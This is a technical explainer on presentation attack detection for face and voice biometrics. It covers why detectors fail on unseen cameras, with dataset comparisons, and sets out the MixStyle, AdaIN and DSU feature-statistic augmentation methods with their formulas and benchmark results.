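# MixStyle and domain generalisation for security classifiers under unseen capture conditions

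## Why detectors trained on some cameras and microphones fail on others

A biometric system recognises people by a bodily trait such as the face, voice or fingerprint. An attacker can impersonate someone by holding a printed photograph up to the camera, playing a recording into the microphone or pressing a moulded finger onto the reader. These are presentation attacks, in which the attacker shows the sensor a fake and leaves the software alone. Presentation attack detection (PAD) distinguishes these fakes from bona fide inputs, meaning genuine inputs from a live person. For faces and voices, PAD is also called anti-spoofing.

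Most current detectors are neural networks that learn from labelled recordings. They perform very well on recordings from the same cameras and rooms, but often badly once those change. Domain generalisation methods aim to prevent this drop in performance by changing how the network is trained, without using any data from the new setting. MixStyle, one of the simplest, mixes the means and standard deviations of a network's internal features between training examples.

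### From the camera to the decision

When someone tries to unlock a phone with their face, the phone's software sharpens, denoises and compresses the image from the sensor. A face detector then cuts out the face and scales the crop to a fixed size, commonly 224 × 224 pixels. The PAD network turns the crop into a single score, which is high when the input looks bona fide. A video produces many scores, which have to be combined. Fang and Damer's *Face Presentation Attack Detection by Excavating Causal Clues and Adapting Embedding Statistics* averages the scores of 25 frames from each clip. The phone then compares the result with a threshold and stays locked if the score is below it. Otherwise, face recognition checks whose face it is.

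The score depends on faint traces. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) lists the texture of paper, the moiré patterns (interference stripes) that a display produces on camera, and the missing depth of a flat picture. Anything between the light source and the cropped image can disturb these traces. A good lens may resolve printing dots that a cheap one blurs, and heavy noise reduction may smooth live skin until it resembles paper. An input's capture conditions are the sensor, lighting, room, distance, codec and processing involved in recording it.

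### Counting the errors

A detector can accept an attack or reject a bona fide input, and the usual measures count these errors separately. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks accepted as bona fide, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of bona fide inputs rejected as attacks. If a detector accepts 8 of 100 attacks and rejects 24 of 200 bona fide inputs, its APCER is 8% and its BPCER is 12%. The half total error rate (HTER) is the average of the two, here 10%. Some papers call this average ACER.

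HTER gives both classes equal weight, however many examples of each the test contains. This matters because attacks usually outnumber bona fide clips in PAD data. One standard test set, from the Replay-Attack dataset, has 400 attack clips and 80 bona fide ones, so a detector that rejects every clip gets 83% of them right but has an HTER of 50%, the same as random guessing.

All of these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it in the example would accept more owners but also more attacks, so APCER would rise from 8% and BPCER would fall from 12%. The equal error rate (EER) is the value at which the two meet, which must be between 8% and 12%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bona fide input scores higher than a randomly chosen attack, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and 50% for one no better than chance.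 A detector that ranks inputs perfectly can still have a very poor HTER if its threshold is below every attack's score.

### What changes when the camera changes

Each input *x* has a label *y*, either bona fide or attack. Training data come from a distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and label. A domain is a set of data that share such a distribution, in practice often one dataset or the data from one sensor. A detector trains on source domains, with distribution p_S(x, y), and has to work on a target domain, with distribution p_T(x, y). It can fail when these two distributions differ.

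They can differ in more than one respect. Split the attack inputs by the kind of attack, *a*:

p(x | attack) = Σₐ p(a | attack) · p(x | a)

The factor p(x | a) describes how a given kind of attack appears in the sensor's output. A new phone changes p(x | a) for every kind of attack, because the same print of the same face produces different pixels, and it changes p(x | bona fide) as well. The factor p(a | attack) describes which attacks occur. It changes when criminals adopt a new material or deliberately adapt to the detector, regardless of the camera. A method that makes a network insensitive to camera differences addresses changes in how inputs look, but it doesn't supply examples of attacks missing from the training data.

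Some experiments change the attack and the capture conditions together. In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) bought 28 stretchable masks with printed faces from an online shop and tested five existing detectors on them without retraining. For masks worn over the face, the detectors' mean EERs ranged from 1.95% to 17.41%. The attack was new, but the team also made its own recordings, with an iPhone 11 Pro in an office, so we cannot tell how much of the error came from the masks and how much from the new capture conditions.

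### How a detector comes to rely on the camera

People who build attack datasets use the equipment they have, and they may not record attacks and bona fide inputs with the same equipment. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of each, with 90% of the attacks coming from camera A and 90% of the bona fide inputs from camera B. The rule "camera A means attack" then has an APCER and a BPCER of 10% each, even though it ignores the face. The same rule rejects every owner on a phone whose images resemble camera A's and accepts every attack on one whose images resemble camera B's, so HTER is 50% on both phones. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, and the accidental link between camera and label a spurious correlation.

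A real example is the CelebA-Spoof Challenge, a public competition whose dataset has 625,537 images of 10,177 people. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2021) report in *CelebA-Spoof Challenge 2020 on Face Anti-Spoofing* that the live images came from the internet, whereas the attack images came directly from the cameras of phones, tablets and PCs. The winning team noticed this difference. It computed a "noise print" for each image, a list of 64 numbers that reflects how a particular camera model processes and compresses its pictures, and trained a network to tell live images from the attack images of each device type. Another of the team's models looked for display borders and paper edges in images with the face removed.

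Unlike a display border, which is real evidence of an attack, a noise print is evidence of where the picture came from. It helped in the competition because the organisers had built the hidden test set of about 30,000 images in the same way as the public data. The top three teams all caught 100% of the attacks while wrongly flagging no more than 5 in 1,000 live images. It is unclear how much the noise print contributed, since the winners combined it with several ordinary detectors and the runners-up reached 100% at that setting by other means. But in a phone login, the bona fide face also comes directly from a phone camera, so the same cue would count against the owner.

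Ordinary testing does not expose this problem. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) explains that when the training, development and test sets all come from one original dataset, they share its spurious correlations, so a model that exploits them scores well until it is tested on a dataset without them. The problem extends beyond faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces unwanted correlations in skin-cancer image collections partly to different imaging devices in different hospitals, and *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) finds that corpus production practices such as volume normalisation have a similar effect in voice data.

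### Ordinary training, adaptation and generalisation

The standard way to train a detector makes shortcuts attractive. It pools all the source data, *n* labelled examples, and searches for the network *h* with the smallest average loss:

R(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, h(xᵢ))

The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Empirical risk minimisation trains the network to minimise R, the average of L over the pooled training data. Papers on domain generalisation use it as their baseline, training the same network on the same data without the method being tested. The network can lower R by using any cue that separates the labels in the pooled data, and R does not measure whether that cue will hold on another camera.

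The two main responses differ in the data they require. Domain adaptation adjusts the model with some data from the target domain, often unlabelled, for instance by making the features of source and target images more similar. Domain generalisation trains only on source domains and has to work on a target domain it has no data from. A phone maker using adaptation has to collect face recordings on a new handset before the detector is ready for it, whereas a detector trained for generalisation should already work on handsets that haven't been designed yet. Fang and Damer consider target data typically unavailable in practice, which is the usual argument for working on generalisation, the harder problem. That argument is good for a bank whose app runs on thousands of phone models, but weaker for a company that installs a single type of door camera and could easily record a few hundred faces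 with it.

### The four MICO datasets

Much of the published evidence on faces rests on four small datasets, whose initials give the MICO protocol its name.

Replay-Attack has the most uniform recording equipment. According to Idiap Research Institute's *Replay-Attack* (2012), one laptop webcam recorded everything, once in a lit office with the blinds down and once with the lights off and the blinds up. University of Oulu's *OULU-NPU*, by contrast, describes recordings from six phones in three sessions with different lighting and backgrounds. According to *Biometric Database*, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, MSU-MFSD simulates unlocking a phone, and CASIA-FASD has three levels of image quality. Michigan State University's *MSU research on face spoof detection earns international honor* names the devices used for MSU-MFSD.

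| Dataset | People | Recording equipment | Attacks | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD (M) | 35 | Google Nexus 5 phone, MacBook Air | printed photos; videos on an iPhone 5S or iPad Air | 280 |
| Idiap Replay-Attack (I) | 50 | MacBook webcam, 320 × 240 pixels | A4 colour prints; photos and videos on an iPhone 3GS or iPad | 1,300, of which 100 for enrolment |
| CASIA-FASD (C) | 50 | low, normal and high image quality | warped photos, cut photos, videos | 600 |
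| OULU-NPU (O) | 55 | front cameras of six phones | prints from two printers; videos on two displays | 4,950 |

Papers do not always agree on the counts: Fang and Damer give Replay-Attack 300 videos, against the 1,300 on Idiap's own page.

The protocol trains a detector on three of the four datasets and tests it on the fourth, repeating this until each dataset has been the target once. O&C&I → M denotes the run that tests on MSU-MFSD. Papers usually report HTER and AUC for each run and on average. Leaving out a dataset changes the camera, room, people, printers and screens all at once. When CASIA-FASD is the target, the attacks change too, because none of the other three datasets lists cut photos, in which the attacker looks out through eyeholes. A MICO result therefore mostly, but not purely, measures robustness to new capture conditions.

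### The size of the drop

Detectors have little room left to improve when they are trained and tested on the same dataset. *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (2026) reports an average error of 0.42% on OULU-NPU, with no attacks accepted and 0.83% of bona fide inputs rejected.

Error rates can rise sharply when a detector is tested on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) tested DeepPixBiS, a compact network that learns to mark every region of a face image as live or fake. After training on MSU-MFSD, its average error was 7.9% on that dataset's own test clips but between 36.5% and 49.7% on the other three datasets. The upper end of that range is close to guessing. Much larger networks can have the same problem. InternViT-6B, the strongest of the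 study's 24 large pretrained image networks on same-dataset tests, went from 4.4% to between 14.7% and 45.3% with the same training data, although the study trained only a final layer on top of that network's fixed features.

These results are for one source dataset, and pooling several lowers the error even without any special method. Fang and Damer trained an ordinary ResNet-18, a widely used mid-sized image network, on one dataset at a time and found an average HTER of 25.01% over the twelve pairs of source and target. With three source datasets, in the MICO protocol, the average fell to 17.41%, with individual results from 14.67% on CASIA-FASD to 22.70% on Replay-Attack. The choice of source also appears to matter. The network trained on Replay-Attack, which used one webcam, had an average HTER of 29.8% over its three targets, while the network trained on OULU-NPU, which used six phones,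 averaged 20.6%. The variety of cameras may explain only part of this difference, because OULU-NPU is also by far the largest of the four datasets and the two networks were not tested on the same three targets.

Still, at 17.41%, roughly one decision in six is wrong when the two classes are weighted equally, which is far too many for a login. Fang and Damer also plotted this baseline's internal features with OULU-NPU as the target. Images from the same dataset clustered together, although the training labels only distinguished bona fide inputs from attacks. Such plots can mislead because they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network's features encoded the camera as well as evidence of an attack.

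## How MixStyle works

MixStyle adds a small calculation to a few layers of a network during training. The architecture, loss and labels stay the same, and the finished detector performs the same computation as one trained without MixStyle. The calculation comes from style transfer, which renders a photograph in the style of a chosen painting.

### Feature maps and channels

A convolutional network such as ResNet-18 slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces one number at every position, high where the local pattern matches the filter and low elsewhere. This grid of numbers is called a channel, and a layer's channels together form its feature map. ResNet-18 has four groups of layers, called residual blocks. For a face crop of 224 × 224 pixels, the first block outputs 64 channels of 56 × 56 positions and the last outputs 512 channels of 7 × 7. Early channels mostly respond to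 edges, colours and fine texture, while later ones mostly respond to larger and more meaningful parts.

Write x_{c,h,w} for the value in channel *c* at row *h* and column *w* of a feature map with H rows and W columns. The feature statistics of the input are the mean and standard deviation of each channel:

μ_c(x) = (1/HW) Σ_h Σ_w x_{c,h,w}

σ_c(x) = √[ (1/HW) Σ_h Σ_w (x_{c,h,w} − μ_c(x))² ]

A channel's mean measures how strongly its pattern is present in the image overall, and its standard deviation measures how much that strength varies from place to place. Neither depends on where the pattern occurs. If a channel responds to fine grain, its mean will be higher for images from a noisy webcam than for images from a phone that smooths its pictures, whoever is in them.

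### Instance normalisation and AdaIN

Early style transfer adjusted an image step by step until its statistics matched those of the painting, which took minutes. Faster methods trained a network to repaint a photograph in one pass, but the results were worse. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016), in *Instance Normalization*, suspected that contrast was part of the problem. The repainted picture should have the contrast of the painting, so the network has to discard the contrast of the photograph. Their network used batch normalisation, which computes one mean and one deviation per channel over a whole batch of images and therefore leaves the differences between those images in place. They replaced it with instance normalisation, which treats every channel of every image separately:

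IN(x)_c = γ_c · (x_c − μ_c(x)) / σ_c(x) + β_c

The fraction gives each channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Later versions of the formula also include two numbers, γ_c and β_c, which then set a new standard deviation and mean. The network learns these numbers during training and uses the same ones for all images.

Ulyanov and colleagues supported the change with example pictures, which improved a great deal, but contrast explained only part of the improvement. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, trained networks with each kind of normalisation on three sets of images: the originals, the same images with equalised contrast, and the same images repainted in a single style. Instance normalisation kept its advantage when contrast was equal but lost most of it when style was equal. They concluded that instance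 normalisation removes an image's style, which lies largely in its channel means and deviations.

If one choice of γ and β produces one style, other choices should produce others. Adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) takes them from a second image *y*:

AdaIN(x, y)_c = σ_c(y) · (x_c − μ_c(x)) / σ_c(x) + μ_c(y)

Huang and Belongie give the example of a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high average in that channel. AdaIN gives the photograph the same high average but keeps its spatial layout. A second network, the decoder, then turns the altered features back into a picture. They also blended several paintings by feeding the decoder a weighted average of AdaIN outputs. Because the formula is linear in σ(y) and μ(y), this is equivalent to averaging the paintings' statistics, which is what MixStyle does with training images.

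### The algorithm

A classifier doesn't need to produce a picture. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, therefore left out the decoder, changed the statistics inside the classifier itself and passed the altered features on to the next layer. At each chosen layer, the procedure for a batch of training inputs is as follows:

1. With probability 0.5, skip the remaining steps and pass the whole batch on unchanged.
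2. Compute μ(x) and σ(x) for every channel of every input, and block their gradients.
3. Normalise each input: subtract μ(x) and divide by σ(x).
4. Shuffle the batch, so that each input *x* gets a partner *x̃*.
5. Draw a weight λ between 0 and 1 for each input from the distribution Beta(α, α), with α = 0.1.
6. Mix the statistics of the two inputs.
7. Rescale the normalised input with the mixed statistics.

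The last two steps are:

γ_mix = λσ(x) + (1 − λ)σ(x̃)

β_mix = λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(x̃)

MixStyle(x) = γ_mix · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β_mix

With λ = 1 the input does not change, and with λ = 0 the formula is AdaIN. All channels of an input share one λ, so its whole style moves towards the partner's by the same proportion. The input keeps its own label. Networks usually have MixStyle at two or three layers, each with its own shuffle, so an input can have a different partner at each layer. With three layers, one batch in eight passes through unmixed.

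After each batch, training computes how a small change in every earlier number would have altered the loss, and adjusts the filters accordingly. Step 2 blocks the gradients by treating the means and deviations as constants in that calculation. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) explain in *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, the extended journal version of the paper, that this keeps training from erasing the effect of the augmentation. Otherwise the earlier layers could learn to compensate for the mixing, and the later layers would no longer have to cope with it.

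The shuffle in step 4 has two versions. If the training data are labelled by domain, half the batch can come from one domain and half from another, and each input is paired with one from the other half. Without domain labels, a random shuffle of the batch is enough. With three source domains of equal size, about a third of the random pairs come from the same domain. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, a theoretical study from 2026, treats the blends as additional domains, so its experiments mix each pair of three source domains and count six sources in total.

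Neither version uses the class labels. In PAD, a live face can therefore receive the statistics of a printed face and keep its bona fide label, which is why some PAD methods use class labels to choose which images to mix. Other variants change what gets mixed. *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) lists methods that draw the statistics from a Gaussian distribution or match more than the mean and standard deviation, and some voice detectors mix statistics for each frequency band.

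The Beta distribution in step 5 determines how evenly the styles are blended. Its density for α = 0.1 is proportional to λ^(−0.9) · (1 − λ)^(−0.9), which is very high near 0 and 1 and low in between. About 81% of draws give one of the two styles more than 90% of the weight, and fewer than 4% give a λ between 0.4 and 0.6. So an input usually either keeps its own style almost intact or takes on nearly all of its partner's.

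MixStyle is applied only during training, so the network still receives the style of each new image at test time. Its later layers, however, have learned from features whose style often differed from that of the original image. Instance normalisation, by contrast, removes the style from every input in both training and use, including any style that might help with the decision.

### One channel by hand

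Suppose a channel has only four positions. For input A their values are 1, 3, 1, 3, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Its partner, input B, has mean 12 and standard deviation 2 in the same channel, and the draw gives λ = 0.9.

- Normalising A gives −1, 1, −1, 1.
- The mixed mean is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.0.
- The mixed deviation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1.
- Multiplying by 1.1 and adding 3.0 turns A into 1.9, 4.1, 1.9, 4.1.

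The alternation of low and high values survives, while the overall level has moved a tenth of the way towards B. With λ = 0.1, the mixed mean would be 11 and the mixed deviation 1.9, and A would become 9.1, 12.9, 9.1, 12.9. (Anyone who checks this in PyTorch, the software for which the paper gives pseudo-code, will get slightly different numbers, because its variance function divides by one less than the number of positions by default. The difference is negligible on a grid of 56 × 56.)

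Suppose this channel responds to sensor noise, A comes from a phone, B comes from a webcam, and most of the webcam images in the training data are attacks. Ordinary training can lower the loss by teaching the network the rule "a mean above 7 is an attack". MixStyle weakens that rule because bona fide phone images sometimes get a mean of 11, and webcam attacks a mean of 3. The pattern across positions becomes the more reliable cue. But the mixed mean always lies between 2 and 12, so MixStyle does not train the network on the mean of 20 that a new camera might give.

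### The first results

The original experiments, which did not involve attacks, mainly used PACS. This dataset has 9,991 images of seven classes, such as dogs and horses, in four domains: art paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three of these domains and tested it on the fourth, as the MICO protocol does with face datasets. The figures are percentages of correctly classified images.

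| Test domain | Ordinary training | MixStyle, random shuffle | MixStyle, domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 77.0 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
| Cartoon | 75.9 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Photo | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.1 |
| Sketch | 69.2 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Average | 79.5 | 82.8 | 83.7 |

Accuracy rose most on art paintings and sketches, and by about three points on cartoons. It barely rose on photos, since ordinary training already classified 96% of them correctly. Accuracy on new images from the source domains did not fall, at 99.56% with MixStyle and 99.50% without it. More general ways of varying the training data did not help. Mixup, which averages pairs of whole images along with their labels, reached 78.5%, a point below ordinary training. Another method, which trains a separate network to generate images in new styles, matched the random-shuffle version at 82.8% but needed much more memory and training time.

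Person re-identification, the task of finding further pictures of the same person taken by other cameras, is closer to the problem of an unseen camera. Market1501 has 32,668 images from six cameras and Duke has 36,411 from eight, and the two datasets differ in background, lighting, resolution and viewpoint. The usual measure is mean average precision (mAP), which is 100% when all the correct matches are at the top of the ranked list. MixStyle with random shuffling raised the mAP of a ResNet-50 trained on Market1501 and tested on Duke from 19.3% to 23.8%, and from 20.4% to 24.1% in the opposite direction. OSNet, a network designed for this task, gained less on Duke, from 25.9% to 27.2%. The improvements were consistent across both datasets, but an mAP of 24% is still poor, and most of the difficulty of the new cameras remained.

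Later comparisons are less favourable. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which predates MixStyle, introduced DomainBed, a shared set-up that gives every method the same data splits, tuning and model selection. The paper found that no method it tested beat ordinary training by a significant margin. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) later tested MixStyle under that protocol with a ResNet-50. MixStyle did slightly better than the paper's own ordinary training on PACS (85.2% against 84.2%). It did much worse on Office-Home, a dataset of household and office objects (60.4% against 67.6%), and also worse on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photos from automatic cameras at different places (44.0% against 47.8%). Over five datasets, MixStyle averaged 60.3% and ordinary training 64.2%.

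That result may partly reflect the settings used. *Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization* (2023), using the same type of network, reports 70.2% on Office-Home for MixStyle and 70.1% for ordinary training. Its MixStyle figure is almost ten points above the one from Cha and colleagues. On PACS, *Test-Time Style Shifting* (2023) reports 85.8% for MixStyle and 85.5% for ordinary training. It also finds that MixStyle adds about a point to SWAD, Cha and colleagues' method of averaging a network's weights over many training steps. The original paper's gain of three or four points, obtained with a smaller network and a weaker baseline, therefore looks like the upper end of what to expect on PACS. On datasets whose domains differ in more than style, MixStyle may leave accuracy unchanged or lower it.

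### Where to mix, and how much

Zhou and colleagues also varied the layers after which they applied MixStyle, here with random shuffling.

| MixStyle after residual blocks | PACS accuracy (%) | Market1501 → Duke, mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 79.5 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 80.1 | 22.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 81.6 | 23.8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 82.8 | 22.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 81.7 | 20.6 |
| 1 and 4 | 76.3 | 11.1 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 75.6 | 10.2 |

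Adding the fourth block turns a gain of 3.3 points on PACS into a loss of 3.9, and roughly halves the mAP on Duke. The formulas show why. In a ResNet, an average-pooling layer follows the fourth block and passes only the mean of each channel to the final classifier. The normalised features have a mean of 0, so after MixStyle the mean of each channel is exactly β_mix:

pooled output = λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(x̃)

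The classifier therefore receives a blend of two images' descriptions with the label of only one. In about 40% of draws, λ is below 0.1 and the blend comes almost entirely from the partner image. If a dog is paired with a horse in such a draw, the network learns to call a horse a dog. In plots, the feature statistics cluster by domain in the first three blocks and by class in the fourth, which is consistent with this explanation.

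At earlier layers, the following filters use the pattern across positions as well as the mean. How far mixing can go before it damages the label still depends on the task, as the difference between the two columns shows. The main experiments used the best combination of layers for each task, blocks 1 to 3 for PACS and blocks 1 and 2 for re-identification. The comparisons between combinations appear to come from the unseen test domains, which would make the headline results slightly optimistic. Someone training a detector for a camera that does not exist yet cannot choose layers that way. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that the right layers for a new task remain unclear.

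The other design choices mattered less. Always replacing an input's style with its partner's, as AdaIN does, gave 82.1% on PACS, compared with 82.8% for mixing. This difference is small, since each figure varied by about half a point between runs. The paper's explanation is that blending produces more diverse styles. But raising α from 0.1 to 0.4 makes near-equal blends more common and yet lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 81.7%, which does not fit neatly with that explanation. Mixing may do better than replacement partly because, with α = 0.1, about half the inputs keep most of their own style.

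The choice of mixing partner made a larger difference. When every batch came from a single domain, so that inputs could mix only within that domain, accuracy was 80.4%, less than a point above ordinary training. Random shuffling over all three source domains gave 82.8%, and forcing partners to come from a different domain gave 83.7%. Most of the benefit on PACS therefore came from differences between domains. For a detector, this suggests that MixStyle would help little if all the training recordings came from one camera under similar conditions. The advantage of using domain labels to choose partners is less certain, because on Office-Home, in the journal version, random shuffling did slightly better than cross-domain pairing (65.5% against 64.8%, with ordinary training at 64.7%).

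### Adding unlabelled data

The journal version extends the method to images without labels. Each labelled image mixes its statistics with those of an unlabelled one, which then needs some label of its own to train on. The network supplies it: it classifies a lightly altered copy of the unlabelled image a(x′), and its most probable class becomes the pseudo-label q′. If the network gives that class a probability of at least 0.95, training then requires the same answer for a heavily altered copy A(x′):

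ℓ_u = Σ 1[max p(a(x′)) ≥ 0.95] · H(q′, p(A(x′)))

Here *p* is the network's list of class probabilities, H is the usual classification loss, and 1[…] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This part comes from FixMatch, a method for learning from unlabelled images, and MixStyle adds the mixing.

Zhou and colleagues tested MixStyle with FixMatch on PACS, using only ten labelled images per class in each source domain, or 210 in total. Ordinary training reached 63.4% accuracy, and MixStyle on the labelled images alone reached 69.7%, twice the gain it had with full labels. When the remaining source images were added as unlabelled data, FixMatch reached 77.1% without mixing and 81.2% with it. FixMatch's pseudo-labels therefore account for more of the improvement than mixing does, though mixing still adds four points. On Office-Home, FixMatch reached 57.9% without mixing and 59.2% with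 it.

The unlabelled images can also come from the target domain, in which case the method becomes domain adaptation. In one test, a network trained only on computer-generated pictures had an accuracy of 52.4% on real photos. FixMatch raised this to 77.1% and FixMatch with MixStyle to 80.0%, although a specialised adaptation method reached 82.7%. A detector that adapts to a new handset in this way generates its own pseudo-labels, so if it confidently accepts attacks on that handset, it will then train on those mistakes.

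## Which capture changes feature statistics can represent

MixStyle is based on the assumption that a new camera mainly changes the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel and leaves the spatial pattern unchanged. A change in exposure nearly fits this assumption. Blur, compression and the stripes in a photograph of a screen fit it only partly, and several later methods are designed to simulate a wider range of changes.

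### Gain and offset

Suppose a second camera records the same scene, and every value in a channel comes out *a* times as large plus a constant *b*. A longer exposure acts roughly like a gain *a* above 1, and stray light in the lens roughly like an offset *b*. The statistics then become:

x′ = a·x + b

μ(x′) = a·μ(x) + b

σ(x′) = |a|·σ(x)

The offset has no effect on σ because it moves every value and the mean by the same amount. For a positive gain, normalising the second recording gives:

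(x′ − μ(x′)) / σ(x′) = a·(x − μ(x)) / (a·σ(x)) = (x − μ(x)) / σ(x)

This is the first recording after normalisation, so the difference between the cameras has disappeared. If MixStyle pairs the two recordings and draws a weight λ, its formula reduces to:

MixStyle(x) = [λ + (1 − λ)a]·x + (1 − λ)b

A third camera with an intermediate gain and offset would give the same values. With a = 0.5, b = 10 and λ = 0.5, its gain would be 0.75 and its offset would be 5.

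In training, the partner image usually shows another person in another room. Its statistics depend on skin tone and background as well as on the camera, so the blend does not change the capture conditions alone.

The camera also acts on pixels, whereas MixStyle acts on features. A filter computes a weighted sum of pixels, so a gain *a* and offset *b* in the pixels become a gain *a* and an offset of *b* times the sum of the weights in the channel. Most convolutional networks then set negative values to zero, which preserves a gain but may not preserve an offset. For example, the values −3, −1 and 3 become 0, 0 and 3. Adding an offset of 2 first gives −1, 1 and 5, which become 0, 1 and 5. No gain and offset can turn 0, 0 and 3 into 0, 1 and 5, because they would change the two equal values in the same way. White balance causes a similar problem because it scales each colour differently and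 most filters combine colours. After the first residual block, where MixStyle usually starts, a gain and offset therefore only approximate even a simple change of exposure.

Even such simple changes can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation*, Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested a network trained to label roads, cars and people in video game images. They changed only the mean and standard deviation of each test image's three colour channels, six numbers in all, and left the scene unchanged. Accuracy fell sharply, most of all when the new values came from real street photographs.

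### Cameras outside the training range

MixStyle's mixed statistics always lie between those of two training images, so it never simulates a camera darker than every image in the training set. The detector may still work on such a camera, but it has not been trained on comparable features. The darkest individual images set this limit, so a few very dark recordings in the source data widen the range even if most are bright.

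MixStyle can produce fewer styles than the range of each channel suggests, because all channels share one λ when two images are blended. After the first residual block of a ResNet-18, an image's style consists of 128 numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each of 64 channels, and the blends of two images lie on a straight line between two points in that 128-dimensional space. If camera A is noisy with warm colours and camera B is clean with cold colours, blending their images at this layer can simulate a moderately noisy camera with neutral colours, but not a noisy camera with cold colours. A second MixStyle layer with a different partner adds some variety.

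### Blur, moiré, compression and glare

A channel's mean and standard deviation do not show where its high and low values are. The rows 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 both have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, though the first is a fine stripe pattern and the second is a single edge.

A later filter can turn that difference in arrangement into a difference in level. For example, a channel that computes the absolute difference between neighbours has a mean of 4 for the stripe and about 0.6 for the edge. Channels that respond to texture work in a similar way, so moiré raises the mean of channels tuned to stripes of its spacing, and blur lowers the mean and deviation of channels tuned to fine detail. If a channel responded to only one spacing, blur would act on it only as a gain below 1. Real channels respond to a range of spacings, and blur weakens the finest most,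 so it changes the pattern too.

Feature statistics can reflect the presence of a texture but cannot reproduce it. When MixStyle gives a live face the statistics of a photographed screen, the average activation of the channels that respond to stripes rises and their existing variations grow, but no stripes appear, so the later layers receive a combination of features that no camera would produce.

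Normalisation can make the effect of local glare worse. Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 1, and a lamp's reflection raises the values at 5% of its positions by 20. The mean rises by only 1, but the standard deviation rises to about 4.5. If MixStyle then replaces these statistics with those of a partner whose standard deviation is 1, the contrast across the other 95% of the face shrinks to less than a quarter of its original value.

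### Sampling around the observed statistics

Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, dropped the partner image. Their method, DSU (domain shifts with uncertainty), treats each statistic as uncertain and draws a new value from a Gaussian distribution centred on the observed one:

β_c = μ_c(x) + ε·s_c

γ_c = σ_c(x) + ε′·t_c

Here s_c is the standard deviation of the channel's mean across the images in the batch, t_c is the standard deviation of the channel's standard deviation across the same images, and ε and ε′ are random draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network then multiplies the normalised features by γ and adds β, as in MixStyle.

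In the earlier worked example, one channel had a mean of 2 for a phone image and 12 for a webcam image, and a new camera might have given 20. If half the batch resembles the phone image and half the webcam image, s is 5. DSU then gives the webcam image a mean above 20 in about 5% of draws, which MixStyle never does. *PatchDSU* (2025), which extends DSU to spoken keyword recognition, describes the Gaussian's covariance matrix as diagonal, so each channel is drawn independently. DSU can therefore produce statistics that lie off MixStyle's straight lines, but it doesn't model how a real camera changes many channels together. Some draws also produce statistics that no image could have. In the example, about 2% of draws give the phone image a negative standard deviation, which inverts its pattern.

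On PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, DSU reached 84.1% accuracy with a ResNet-18, against 82.8% for MixStyle with random shuffling. The gain is small, since the original MixStyle paper reports 83.7% with domain labels, though DSU does not need those labels. The gain was larger for street scenes, where the network trained on video-game images and had to label photographs from real cities. Mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average overlap between predicted and true regions, was 37.0% with ordinary training, 40.3% with MixStyle and 43.1% with DSU.

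The size of the random changes strongly affects accuracy. When Li and colleagues replaced the measured spread with a fixed value of 1 for every channel, accuracy on PACS fell to 76.9%, below the 79.0% of ordinary training. Drawing the changes from a uniform distribution limited to one measured spread on either side gave 81.9%. DSU also worked best with the last residual block included, where MixStyle seriously reduces accuracy. This is probably because DSU centres its changes on the image's own statistics, so the classifier receives a noisy description of the right image instead of a description of its partner.

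*Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2021) also samples from a Gaussian. It splits the features into coarse and fine components and restyles only the coarse one. This preserves structure and, in a detector, might preserve printing dots or moiré, but it would not simulate a camera that blurs them.

### A test by type of change

Li and colleagues also tested DSU on ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. The figures below are errors as a percentage of those of AlexNet, an early image network, so lower is better. APR, another training method, alters the training images themselves by recombining their frequency components.

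| Change to the image | Ordinary training | DSU | APR | APR and DSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56 | 55 | 54 | 53 |
| Contrast | 70 | 68 | 63 | 56 |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 71 | 69 | 69 |
| Motion blur | 76 | 77 | 69 | 67 |
| JPEG compression | 73 | 71 | 65 | 65 |
| Pixelation | 76 | 65 | 65 | 66 |
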